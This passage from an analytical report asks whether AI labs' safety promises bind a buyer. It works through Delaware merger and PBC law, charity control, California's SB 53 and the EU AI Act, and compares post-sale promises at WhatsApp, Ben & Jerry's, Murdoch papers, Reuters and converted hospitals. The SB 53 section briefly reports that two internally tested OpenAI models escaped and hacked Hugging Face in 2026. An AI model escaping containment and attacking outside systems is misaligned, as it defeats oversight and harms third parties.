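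Goodreads' moderation figures rose sharply at about this time in 2023. Goodreads reported the third-quarter figures to the attorney general and covered the fourth quarter in a second report. Both reports count only content flagged as harassment or hate speech.

| | July to September 2023 | October to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 8,493 | 19,018 |
| Items removed | 584 | 2,136 |
| Reviews among the items removed | 356 | 1,712 |
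| Removed items that staff had flagged | 215 | 1,266 |

Goodreads had asked members to report more, and they did, but staff accounted for most of the growth in removals. Goodreads still left up nearly nine in ten of the items flagged in the last quarter. No member appealed a decision in either period, in contrast to the thousands of angry comments in 2013. The figures don't show how often Goodreads deletes a review merely for being about the author, because that is a separate offence. Goodreads' report for late 2025 contains no counts.

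### Neglect or interference?

Critics in recent years have mostly accused Amazon of neglecting Goodreads. Derk's LitReactor column compares Amazon to a landlord who has not abused the tenants but has skipped basic maintenance. Amazon had promised to "do no harm", Derk writes, and it kept the promise without making anything better. A student analysis on a Harvard website similarly finds that Goodreads has apparently not invested in user experience since the early 2010s, and attributes this to a lack of serious competition. If that is right, an independent Goodreads with as little competition might have stagnated too.

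Goodreads has not been entirely neglected. By autumn 2026 it was announcing half and quarter stars in *Readers’ #1 Request*, after years of requests. It has also made changes that suit people with books to promote. When members enter a giveaway, Goodreads automatically adds the book to their "want to read" shelf, which started another argument about who controls the shelves. *Who Decides What Is Read on Goodreads* (2025) measured incentivized reviews using old datasets collected from the site and found that sponsored content was increasing. Amazon was still cutting back in December 2026, when it confirmed the loss of fewer than 1,000 corporate jobs across several units, including Kindle and books (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*).

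For most members, neglect has probably changed Goodreads more than interference has. The 2013 rule affected a tiny share of reviews, while everyone who used the site had to put up with its ageing design. Amazon's later inattention also makes it slightly less likely that it ordered a rule about shelf names within months of the purchase. This is weak evidence, though, because a new owner may well watch a company more closely in the first year than in the tenth.

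## Which promises legally bind a buyer, and who can enforce them?

A buyer that owns all of a company's shares can lawfully drop a promise the company made unless someone outside the buyer's control has a legal right to enforce it. Whether anyone has that right depends largely on the form of the promise.

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, promises not to release a model that fails test X. Alder is incorporated in Delaware, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, and a larger firm buys it through a merger. Alder could have made the promise in any of six forms.

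| Form of the promise | Who can change it | Who can sue | Likely remedy | How the buyer can lawfully end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Alder's managers or board | Consumer-protection authorities; sometimes customers who lost money | An order to stop deceiving people, occasionally refunds | Publish a different policy |
| Merger covenant | The parties to the contract | The parties and anyone the contract names | An order to perform | Obtain a waiver or wait for the covenant to expire |
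| Clause in the certificate | The board and a majority of the shares | Shareholders, some only with a large enough holding | An order, rarely damages | Vote its own shares to delete the clause |
| Special share class | The board, a majority of the shares and usually the class itself | Holders of the special shares | An order blocking the release | Win the class's consent, or use a merger that its veto does not cover |
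| Nonprofit control | The charity's board, within charity law | The attorney general, the charity's directors and a few others | An order, removal of directors or recovery of assets | Pay the charity fair value for its control, if the sale also serves its purpose |
| Regulatory undertaking | The authority and the company together | The authority | An order, or penalties if the terms allow them | Negotiate a release or wait for expiry |

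### How a merger can delete a promise

Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, Alder's board must first approve a merger agreement and declare it advisable. Alder must then give every shareholder at least 20 days' notice of a meeting. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must vote in favour, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If Alder's shares trade on an exchange, the buyer can avoid the meeting by making a public offer for all the voting shares and acquiring as many as the vote would have required.

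In a typical deal, the buyer creates an empty subsidiary and merges it into Alder, whose shareholders receive cash. Alder survives as a company that the buyer wholly owns. The merger agreement can also replace Alder's certificate of incorporation "in its entirety" when the merger takes effect. Shareholders who are about to give up their stake can therefore approve the sale and delete the promise in a single vote.

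A shareholder who objects to an acquisition can often ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of their shares, and then collect that amount. This protects shareholders who think the price is too low. But if someone voted against the deal to preserve a safety test, they are only paid for their shares, and the buyer can still drop the test.

Merger law protects promises to outsiders that Alder was already legally bound to keep. If Alder merges into the buyer and disappears, its debts, liabilities and duties pass to the surviving company, and others can enforce them as if that company had taken them on. So if Alder had signed a contract giving an independent laboratory the right to run test X before each release, the merger alone would not cancel it, though the contract might let Alder withdraw after a change of ownership. A buyer who purchases Alder's technology without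 merging generally takes on only the contracts it agrees to accept.

### When breaking a public promise is deceptive

If the promise is only a page on Alder's website, the main legal constraint is consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and only the FTC can enforce it. If Alder's new owner tells customers that a model passed test X when it failed, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, provided it was likely to affect what customers did. But the owner could take the promise down, announce a new policy and then release the model, since customers who read the announcement would know what they were getting.

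The FTC has been stricter about personal data. In 2014 it warned Facebook and WhatsApp that WhatsApp would still have to honour its privacy promises after Facebook bought it. People had already handed over their data relying on those promises and could not easily take it back. Alder's customers have a weaker claim, because relying on a promise about future models doesn't usually commit them to anything beyond a subscription they can cancel.

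California's unfair competition law allows private lawsuits, but plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Most people who fear an unsafe model have lost neither when a lab releases it. Goodreads members would also have struggled to meet this requirement in 2013, because they had paid nothing to use the site.

### Why the public cannot enforce a merger covenant

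Alder's founders might get the buyer to promise in the merger agreement that Alder will keep using test X for ten years. That promise binds the buyer, but somebody has to be able to sue to enforce it. Alder also signed the agreement, but it will not sue because the buyer now controls it.

The former shareholders are more promising plaintiffs. The Delaware Code lets a merger agreement appoint a representative with "sole and exclusive authority" to enforce their rights or settle their claims. Once the shareholders have approved the agreement, the appointment is irrevocable and binds all of them, including those who voted against it. This avoids hundreds of separate lawsuits, but enforcement then depends on one representative's willingness to act. The representative can even be the surviving company or one of its officers, so if the founders' lawyers overlooked this, an employee of the buyer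 could decide whether to sue it.

Users and the public are in an even worse position. Under American contract law, outsiders who benefit from a contract can enforce it only if the parties meant to give them a right under it. Merger agreements usually contain a clause denying rights to third parties, with narrow exceptions such as insurance for departing directors. Buyers want that clause because almost anyone could otherwise sue over a promise to humanity at large. Sellers seldom resist, because the clause also lets the parties change the deal without asking outsiders.

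Even a plaintiff with standing needs a suitable remedy. A former shareholder loses no money when Alder releases a model that failed test X, so a court would have little reason to award damages. The agreement would have to let the shareholder ask for a court order to perform the promise. Delaware law allows merger agreements to set penalties, which may include the premium that shareholders would have received, but that provision covers obligations due before the merger takes effect, not promises about later releases.

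Founders who want a covenant to last could name an independent foundation as a party with the right to enforce it, give the foundation access to the test results, and require its consent to any amendment. The foundation would also need enough money to sue a very large company. A buyer might well refuse such terms or offer less for the company.

### Clauses in the certificate and the duties of PBC directors

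A promise in Alder's certificate is harder to change than a policy, at least until the sale. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires a board resolution and, for most amendments, a majority of the outstanding voting shares. A certificate can demand a larger majority, and the company cannot remove that requirement by a smaller vote. Such a requirement can prevent a buyer who owns 60% of the shares from changing the promise, but not a buyer who owns all of them.

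Delaware used to give public benefit corporations (PBCs) extra protection. To become a PBC under the Delaware General Assembly's original act, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90% of every class of its shares. Justia's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows that by 2019 the threshold had fallen to two-thirds of the voting shares. The rule for leaving mattered more to a buyer. LegalFix's *Section 363* preserves an older text under which a PBC needed a two-thirds vote to delete its public purpose or to merge in a way that ended its PBC status. Delaware repealed these special votes in 2020, so the ordinary majority now applies unless the certificate sets a higher one. The old rule for leaving would have helped most against a contested sale, because two-thirds of the shareholders might well have approved a friendly deal at a high price anyway.

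The wording of the clause affects who can sue. If the certificate flatly prohibits releasing a model that fails test X, any shareholder can ask a court to stop the company from exceeding its powers. If the certificate names only a broad purpose, such as developing AI safely, shareholders must argue that the directors failed to balance that purpose properly against other interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* limits such lawsuits to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

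If Alder were privately held and worth $100 billion, its shareholders would need a combined stake of $2 billion to sue, compared with $2 million if it were listed at the same value. Going public exposes a lab to new shareholders and possible takeovers, but it also makes a lawsuit possible for people who could never have bought 2% of the company. After a complete takeover, however, the buyer owns all the shares, so nobody else qualifies to sue.

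PBC status matters most when directors are deciding whether to sell. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control for cash, courts expect them to seek the best price reasonably available, a duty named after the 1986 case *Revlon*. PBC directors must instead balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the certificate, and the PBC statute has no exception for a sale. Alder's directors could therefore justify accepting $90 billion from a buyer who would keep test X rather than $100 billion from one who would not.

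The directors could probably justify the opposite choice too. The statute considers their duties met if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision to accept an extra $10 billion would rarely fail that test. Owning shares gives a director a conflict of interest only if the same shares would create one in an ordinary company. The directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit.

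Damages are also unlikely. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for many failings less serious than bad faith or a breach of the duty of loyalty. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest do not commit either merely by failing to strike the required balance. A successful plaintiff could still win a court order stopping the directors. A PBC must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but once Alder has a single owner, it reports only to that owner unless its certificate requires publication.

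Legal scholars disagree about whether these rules constrain directors. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), argue that they mostly do not. They found that the PBC form leaves control with shareholders, much as in an ordinary company, and that most of the stated purposes they examined were too vague to have legal force. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, was more hopeful in *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* (2014). He thought the benefit corporation usefully changed how directors are held accountable, but that its success would depend on investors.

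The sceptics are right that the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute is weak on enforcement, since it gives the public no rights, holds directors to a lenient standard and limits who can sue. But a board that wants to turn down a high offer from a careless buyer has a much better defence at a PBC than at an ordinary company, where shareholders might sue over the lost money. PBC status is therefore useful to directors who already care about the promise, but does little to make the others keep it.

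### The power of a special share

Alder could instead give an outside panel a single share that requires the panel's consent before Alder releases a model that fails test X. The Delaware Code requires a company with several classes of stock to describe each class's powers in its certificate, so the share's powers must appear there. The class gets its own vote on any amendment that would change those powers for the worse, even if the certificate otherwise gives it no vote.

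Courts read this protection narrowly. Holders of Class A shares in Fox and Snap sued both companies for amending their certificates without a separate class vote. The amendments shielded company officers from some lawsuits, and the shareholders argued that this took away one of their powers. The case concerned the rule that protects the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class (opinion on the Delaware Courts website). Delaware's Supreme Court decided in January 2024 that a right to sue is not such a power (Morris James, *Delaware Business Litigation Report*). A veto over releases that the certificate grants specifically to one class has a much stronger claim to protection.

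The panel is still at risk from a merger. When a company changes its certificate through a merger, the merger rules apply, and they do not automatically give each class a vote. The merger agreement could convert the panel's share into a small sum of cash. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a class of preferred shareholders to vote on a merger that would have eliminated their shares, because their certificate gave them a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Earlier holders without those words had lost. Alder's panel would need similar wording, and a limit on selling the share so that a later panel could not accept an offer for it.

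### Charities and the attorney general

If a charity controls Alder, different laws apply to the buyer. A charity has no shareholders to buy out, and it must use its assets for its charitable purposes. Delaware law does not authorise a charitable company without shares to merge into an ordinary stock company if the merger would end or impair its charitable status. The PBC statute bars any merger between such a company and a PBC. The buyer therefore cannot absorb the charity and must acquire the charity's shares in Alder or its power to appoint Alder's directors.

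The charity must receive fair value for whatever it gives up, including its power to control Alder. That power can be worth a great deal even if the charity has only a small right to profits. It is difficult to value, especially if the charity exists to keep dangerous models off the market. A charity that feeds the poor can sell a business and spend the proceeds on food, but if this charity sells its veto over Alder's releases, no amount of money may let it do the same job. Its directors must decide whether the sale would serve the charity's purpose, as well as whether the price is fair.

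The state attorney general represents the public's interest in charitable assets. In California, a nonprofit public benefit corporation must generally notify the attorney general at least 20 days before it disposes of all or nearly all its assets. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the transaction, remove directors or recover assets. California also lets the charity's directors, officers and members sue over a breach of charitable trust, as can anyone with a contractual or property interest or the attorney general's authorisation. Donors may have a claim if they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts. Ordinary users of Alder's models do not have the right to sue, even if the charity's purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

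Nonprofit control also depends on the charity's own board. A majority of the governing body of a Delaware company without shares can amend its certificate, unless the certificate requires the members' approval. Charity law limits the board's freedom to redirect existing assets to a new purpose. But a board could still appoint directors at Alder who care little about test X, and an attorney general would find it hard to challenge a series of mildly disappointing appointments.

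An undertaking to a regulator, such as those OpenAI gave to two attorneys general, gives the regulator something more specific to enforce. Its strength depends on its form. Breaching a court order can put a company in contempt, whereas a signed agreement may require the regulator to sue for breach of contract. A letter setting out the company's intentions may only give the regulator grounds to reopen its inquiry. If Alder merges into its buyer, a binding undertaking passes to the surviving company along with Alder's other duties. If the buyer takes only Alder's technology, the regulator would be wise to make the buyer sign the undertaking too.

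### California's SB 53 after a change of owner

A statute binds any buyer who meets its definitions, whether or not the buyer agreed to it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish and follow a frontier safety policy, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

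SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If Alder's framework includes the promise about test X, releasing a model that fails the test breaks the law. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A large developer under the law has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

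A buyer can also change the promise. SB 53 requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model, but lets the developer choose its own tests and thresholds. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Alder's buyer could replace test X with an easier test, publish its reasons and then release the model. The buyer would have to disclose the change, whereas Goodreads members got no such notice before the first deletions in 2013.

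The duties follow the company that trained the model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If the buyer acquires Alder's shares, Alder remains the developer and keeps its duties. It may also take on new ones, because the buyer becomes an affiliate whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but the statute requires control, so a passive minority stake should not be enough. If Alder merges into the buyer, Delaware merger law passes Alder's duties to the surviving company.

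The law is less clear if the buyer acquires only the model, because SB 53 has no clause on selling one. A buyer that runs Alder's model unchanged has not trained it and may owe no duties for it, while Alder, perhaps with few staff left, still meets the definition of a developer. A buyer that retrains the model may become a developer, because the law counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later modifications. But the definition also depends on how much computing the buyer itself has used or intends to use, so a court could read it either way. Most firms able to buy a leading lab already train frontier models and have their own frameworks, which would probably cover an acquired model, and they would not have to adopt Alder's.

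SB 53's main weakness is enforcement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to an official California Assembly analysis. The law does protect whistleblowers. A developer cannot use a contract to stop employees responsible for assessing safety risks from reporting serious dangers or violations of SB 53 to the attorney general, so a buyer could not use a merger's confidentiality terms to block those reports.

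In 2026, California added two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised auditing framework including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These organisations could eventually do some of the checking that SB 53 leaves out. SB 53 also has a gap for unreleased models. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without triggering the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). A buyer who kept Alder's promise about releases could still do dangerous things with a model before releasing it.

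### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed and places it on the European market under its own name. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

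These duties survive the sale of a lab in much the same way. If the buyer acquires Alder's shares, Alder remains the provider, and if Alder merges into the buyer, the surviving company takes its place. A firm that buys only the model and sells it under its own name would probably count as the provider, although the definition does not clearly cover someone who buys a finished model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training.

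The EU's AI Act itself requires evaluation and risk reduction, so the buyer has less freedom to abandon testing altogether than it has in California. It could still replace test X with another adequate method. Many labs have signed the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary and offers one way to show compliance. The buyer could withdraw Alder from the code, but Alder would then have to show the Commission that it was meeting its duties by other means.

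Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Members of the public cannot bring these proceedings, though businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office. A buyer could avoid the duties by keeping Alder's models out of the European market, but would lose the revenue from it.

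## How have promises made at a sale fared in other industries?

Promises made at a sale have a mixed record, and those that lasted did so partly because the buyer had little reason to break them. Nobody has a random sample to test this on. Companies publish few of their sale contracts, and kept promises rarely make the news, so the famous cases lean towards failure. Comparing cases by the legal form of the promise, from a public assurance to a special share, is safer than collecting broken promises, but it still can't show how often promises fail.

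### WhatsApp and Facebook

Facebook agreed in February 2014 to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. WhatsApp collected less data about its users than Facebook did, and both companies told users that WhatsApp's privacy practices would stay the same. That promise was enforceable only under consumer-protection law.

The FTC backed the assurance in April 2014 with a warning letter from Jessica Rich, the head of its consumer-protection bureau. Hunton, a law firm, quotes Rich's observation that WhatsApp's promises went further than the protections Facebook gave its own users. According to PhoneArena's *FTC approves Facebook's acquisition of WhatsApp*, Facebook would also need users' "affirmative consent" before using their data for advertising. But the letter was a warning about existing law, and there was no separate penalty for ignoring it.

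The assurance lasted about two and a half years. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities, for purposes that included advertising and marketing, according to a commentary republished by York University. Existing users could refuse the advertising use, but only within 30 days, which is weaker than being asked for consent first. EPIC (2016), a privacy group, complained to the FTC and cited Rich's letter, but the FTC brought no public case over the change.

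In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information while seeking approval to buy WhatsApp, not for breaking the promise. Facebook had told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match the two services' accounts automatically. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) reports that such matching was already technically possible and that Facebook staff knew it. The fine covered two misleading statements, one in the merger notification and one in reply to a question.

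The Commission said its decision was unrelated to privacy or consumer protection. It left its approval of the purchase in place because in 2014 it had considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts and had found no competition problem. The fine was for misleading the Commission, and it was less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. If Facebook had told the truth in 2014 and still changed the terms in 2016, it would not have received this fine.

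WhatsApp's founders had a contract as well as a public assurance. One of them, Brian Acton, told Forbes in 2018 that Facebook had agreed to immediately give them all their remaining shares if it began making money from WhatsApp without their consent. When Acton tried to use this clause, Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring ways to make money. Acton left without suing and gave up about $850 million. The founders had a large financial incentive to enforce the clause, but it only entitled them to a payment and didn't let them stop Facebook from making money from WhatsApp.

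WhatsApp's privacy improved in one respect after the sale. In 2016 it finished encrypting messages so that neither it nor Facebook could read them. It also kept advertising out of the app until 2025. The broken promise concerned account data, which was much more useful to an advertising company than the ability to read messages would have been.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The promises to Ben & Jerry's were far more detailed. *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022), a court filing, includes the merger agreement that Unilever signed in 2000, so outsiders can read its terms. Unilever would choose only one of the 11 directors, apart from the chief executive. Seven were independent directors who would nominate their own successors, and two came from an outside firm, Meadowbrook Lane.

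The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block new products, changes in product standards, marketing material and uses of the trademark if a majority reasonably thought they would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and chose the chief executive after consulting some of the directors. Unilever also promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing.

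Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, stressed that the arrangement was permanent. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said.

The weakness was in the enforcement clause near the end of the agreement. Individual directors could go to court over the removal or appointment of directors. The agreement also let Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman jointly enforce the promises on jobs, wages and keeping the business in Vermont, and Unilever had to pay their reasonable legal costs. But it named no outside enforcer for the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Only the parties to the contract could enforce those, and they were two Unilever subsidiaries and Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever was about to own.

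Accounts differ on how well the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked at first. Page and Katz (2012), in *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry*, open by warning that key parts of the social mission disappeared soon after the sale. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly by the company's charitable foundation and the independent directors, describes an effective board that prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards against genetically modified ones. The directors had an interest in praising the board's record.

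The first serious public conflict came in 2021, 21 years after the sale, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling its ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The decision upset some American investors and is one reason Fried and Reiter worry that mission guardians may act rashly. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to the brand without the board's consent. The independent directors sued in July and settled in December. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to make several payments, including $5 million to organisations that the board's chair would choose.

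The settlement held for less than two years before the directors sued again in November 2024. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief alleges that Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board if the board went ahead with it. It also alleges that Unilever stopped a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because it mentioned him, and tried to oust the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied censoring anything and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily.

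#### After the separation from Unilever

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as a new company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's. The brief reports that Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's unusual governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within days of the spin-off, Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, including years already served, and introduced a new code of conduct. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members then left, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal.

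The directors argue that Magnum in effect removed them, since the merger agreement set no limit on how long anyone could serve. They have a point about the term limit. Magnum's position on the code of conduct is a little stronger, because the agreement did require directors to follow Unilever's code of business conduct, although the directors complain that the new code would give Magnum control over their personal phones.

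A federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth on 21 August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He found that the "plain meaning" of the agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules. The two claims that survived in full concern missed payments.

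A dismissal at this stage does not settle whether Unilever censored the company. The directors had argued that their primary responsibility for the mission would be an illusion if only Unilever could enforce it. That may well be right, but the parties signed an agreement that left enforcement to Unilever alone.

Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). They have experience in civil rights, free speech and economic equity, so Magnum has not simply filled the board with industry executives. Cohen objected that the company had appointed them improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. Who chose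 the directors matters more here than their views, because the old board's independence rested on its power to nominate its own successors.

In September Magnum accused Mittal in court of abusive behaviour and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit that Mittal had founded. Mittal's lawyers called the accusations intimidation, and Mittal is suing for defamation. If the accusations are true, they support the view that a board that appoints its own members can go wrong with nobody to correct it.

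The foundation is in the worst position. It had received more than $68 million over 24 years, but the agreement guaranteed the money for only ten. After that, Unilever could stop paying if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable", and a trustee who disparaged the company could also put the money at risk. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Magnum insisted in July 2026 that it was "firmly committed" to the funding. But by August the company was planning to replace the foundation. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that the foundation now expects to close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, an account Magnum calls a "mischaracterization".

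Ben & Jerry's sales are up 9% this year, and its revenue is more than $1 billion. Its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, told Brady that the company is still working on refugee support in Britain and has spoken publicly about democracy. Cohen and the other founder, Jerry Greenfield, are unconvinced and are trying to separate the brand from Magnum, according to Neerman (2026), in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*. The old board's supporters doubt that the company will take a position its owner strongly dislikes, which the independent board was meant to make possible.

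### The Times and The Wall Street Journal

Rupert Murdoch has twice bought a famous newspaper after agreeing to protect its editors. He already owned The Sun and the News of the World when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, and the British government attached conditions to its consent. According to UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022), a ministerial statement, these covered the papers' survival as separate titles, the number and powers of independent directors, and editorial control over journalists and political opinion.

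The first conflict came within about a year. Harold Evans, whom Murdoch had made editor of The Times, resigned in March 1982 after Murdoch asked him to go. The independent directors could have blocked a dismissal, but an editor who has lost the owner's support may not want to stay and fight. The conditions remained in force, and the government could have acted on a breach. They formally lasted 41 years, but that overstates how well they protected editors.

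In 2019 the government replaced the conditions with new undertakings that let the two papers share journalists. The *Notice of Acceptance* (2019) from DCMS, the government's culture department, says the old conditions were unclear about roles and responsibilities. DCMS's *Invitation to Comment* says the minister was satisfied that the new undertakings would protect the papers' editorial independence in the long term. Less than two years later, Murdoch's British company asked the government to release it from the new undertakings entirely.

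The papers' editors and independent directors supported the request. The competition regulator thought a release would significantly improve the company's finances, and the media regulator, Ofcom, expected little harm to the range of views in the press. DCMS's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022) records that nobody objected when the minister announced a provisional decision to agree. The release took effect on 10 February 2022.

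*Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end* (Tobitt, 2022) reported that, a month later, 17 directors of the papers' holding company had resigned, leaving only the chief executive and the chief financial officer. In place of the six independent directors that the law had required, the company proposed a voluntary committee of at least three people to handle disputes about independence. The company had made an economic case to the authority that held its promise and got a release, so it broke no promise. The people who might have defended the undertakings had either agreed to give them up or not noticed.

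In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. The Bancroft family controlled Dow Jones through shares with extra votes, so it could ask for conditions as well as a good price. News Corporation signed an agreement creating a special committee of five outsiders, whose approval it needed to appoint or dismiss the Journal's top editor and the editor of its opinion pages.

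The first test came in April 2008, about four months after the sale closed, when Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's top editor, resigned under pressure from the new owners. The committee complained that it had learned of this only once the matter was effectively settled. It could veto a dismissal, but Brauchli had agreed to leave. The committee then approved Robert Thomson, who had edited The Times under Murdoch, as his successor.

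The committee survived this defeat and kept its veto over appointments, which may discourage an owner from proposing someone plainly unsuitable. But although the Bancrofts had the example of The Times, the safeguard they got had much the same weakness. A better clause would have required the committee's approval whenever an editor left before the end of a fixed term, whatever the parties called the departure.

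### Reuters and the founders' share

The news agency Reuters had stronger protection. In 1941 its owners adopted trust principles promising independence, integrity and freedom from bias. When Reuters first sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a founders' share and gave it to a separate company run by trustees. The trustees could use this share to outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to weaken the principles or if one shareholder tried to take control. A single shareholder could usually own no more than 15% of the company.

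The Canadian publisher Thomson merged with Reuters in 2008. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own about 53% of the combined business, so the merger needed the approval of Reuters's trustees. They waived the ownership limit for Woodbridge, which promised in return to use its votes to support the Reuters Trust Principles. The combined company also issued the trustees a new founders' share. The trustees could set terms because the buyer needed their approval, so Reuters did not have to trust the buyer to keep an old promise.

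Eighteen years later, the principles and the share remain, and Reuters has had no public conflict comparable to those at Ben & Jerry's or The Wall Street Journal. When Thomson Reuters sold a majority of its financial data business in 2018, it kept the news agency and secured a 30-year contract for the data business to pay at least $325 million a year for news. The contract gave the agency a steady income in addition to its legal protection.

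The trustees did compromise on the first trust principle, that Reuters shall never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". One family's company, Woodbridge, now owns most of it. The trustees evidently decided that a friendly majority owner was compatible with the purpose of the rule. They may have been right, but their decision shows that even a strong veto depends on the people who hold it. No hostile owner has tested the share, either. Woodbridge had owned newspapers for decades and has shown little wish to tell Reuters what to report, so its restraint may explain Reuters' independence as much as the share does.

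### What larger studies have found

Research on social enterprises after a sale consists mostly of case studies. *Can the Virtuous Mouse and the Wealthy Elephant Live Happily Ever After?* (James Austin and Herman Leonard, 2008) examines Ben & Jerry's, Stonyfield Farm and Tom's of Maine, and the same few companies recur in other studies. These studies can show how a buyer and a mission come into conflict, but they can't provide a failure rate. There seems to be no large study that follows certified B Corps, companies that have passed a private social and environmental assessment, through a change of owner.

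The data on hospitals are better, because many American nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit businesses, often through a sale to a chain, and researchers can compare them with hospitals that did not convert. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (2014), by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha, compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not.

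The converted hospitals' profit margins improved by 1.8 percentage points more than the other hospitals' did. Joynt and colleagues found no corresponding difference in death rates among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, or in the proportion of patients who were poor, Black or Hispanic. On these measures, the new owners made more money without abandoning the patients a charitable hospital exists to serve.

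But in an earlier study, *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan found that deaths among patients rose in the first one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, while profits increased and staffing fell. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. They found no similar decline when for-profit hospitals gave up that status. They suggest that new owners cut the aspects of quality that patients cannot easily see.

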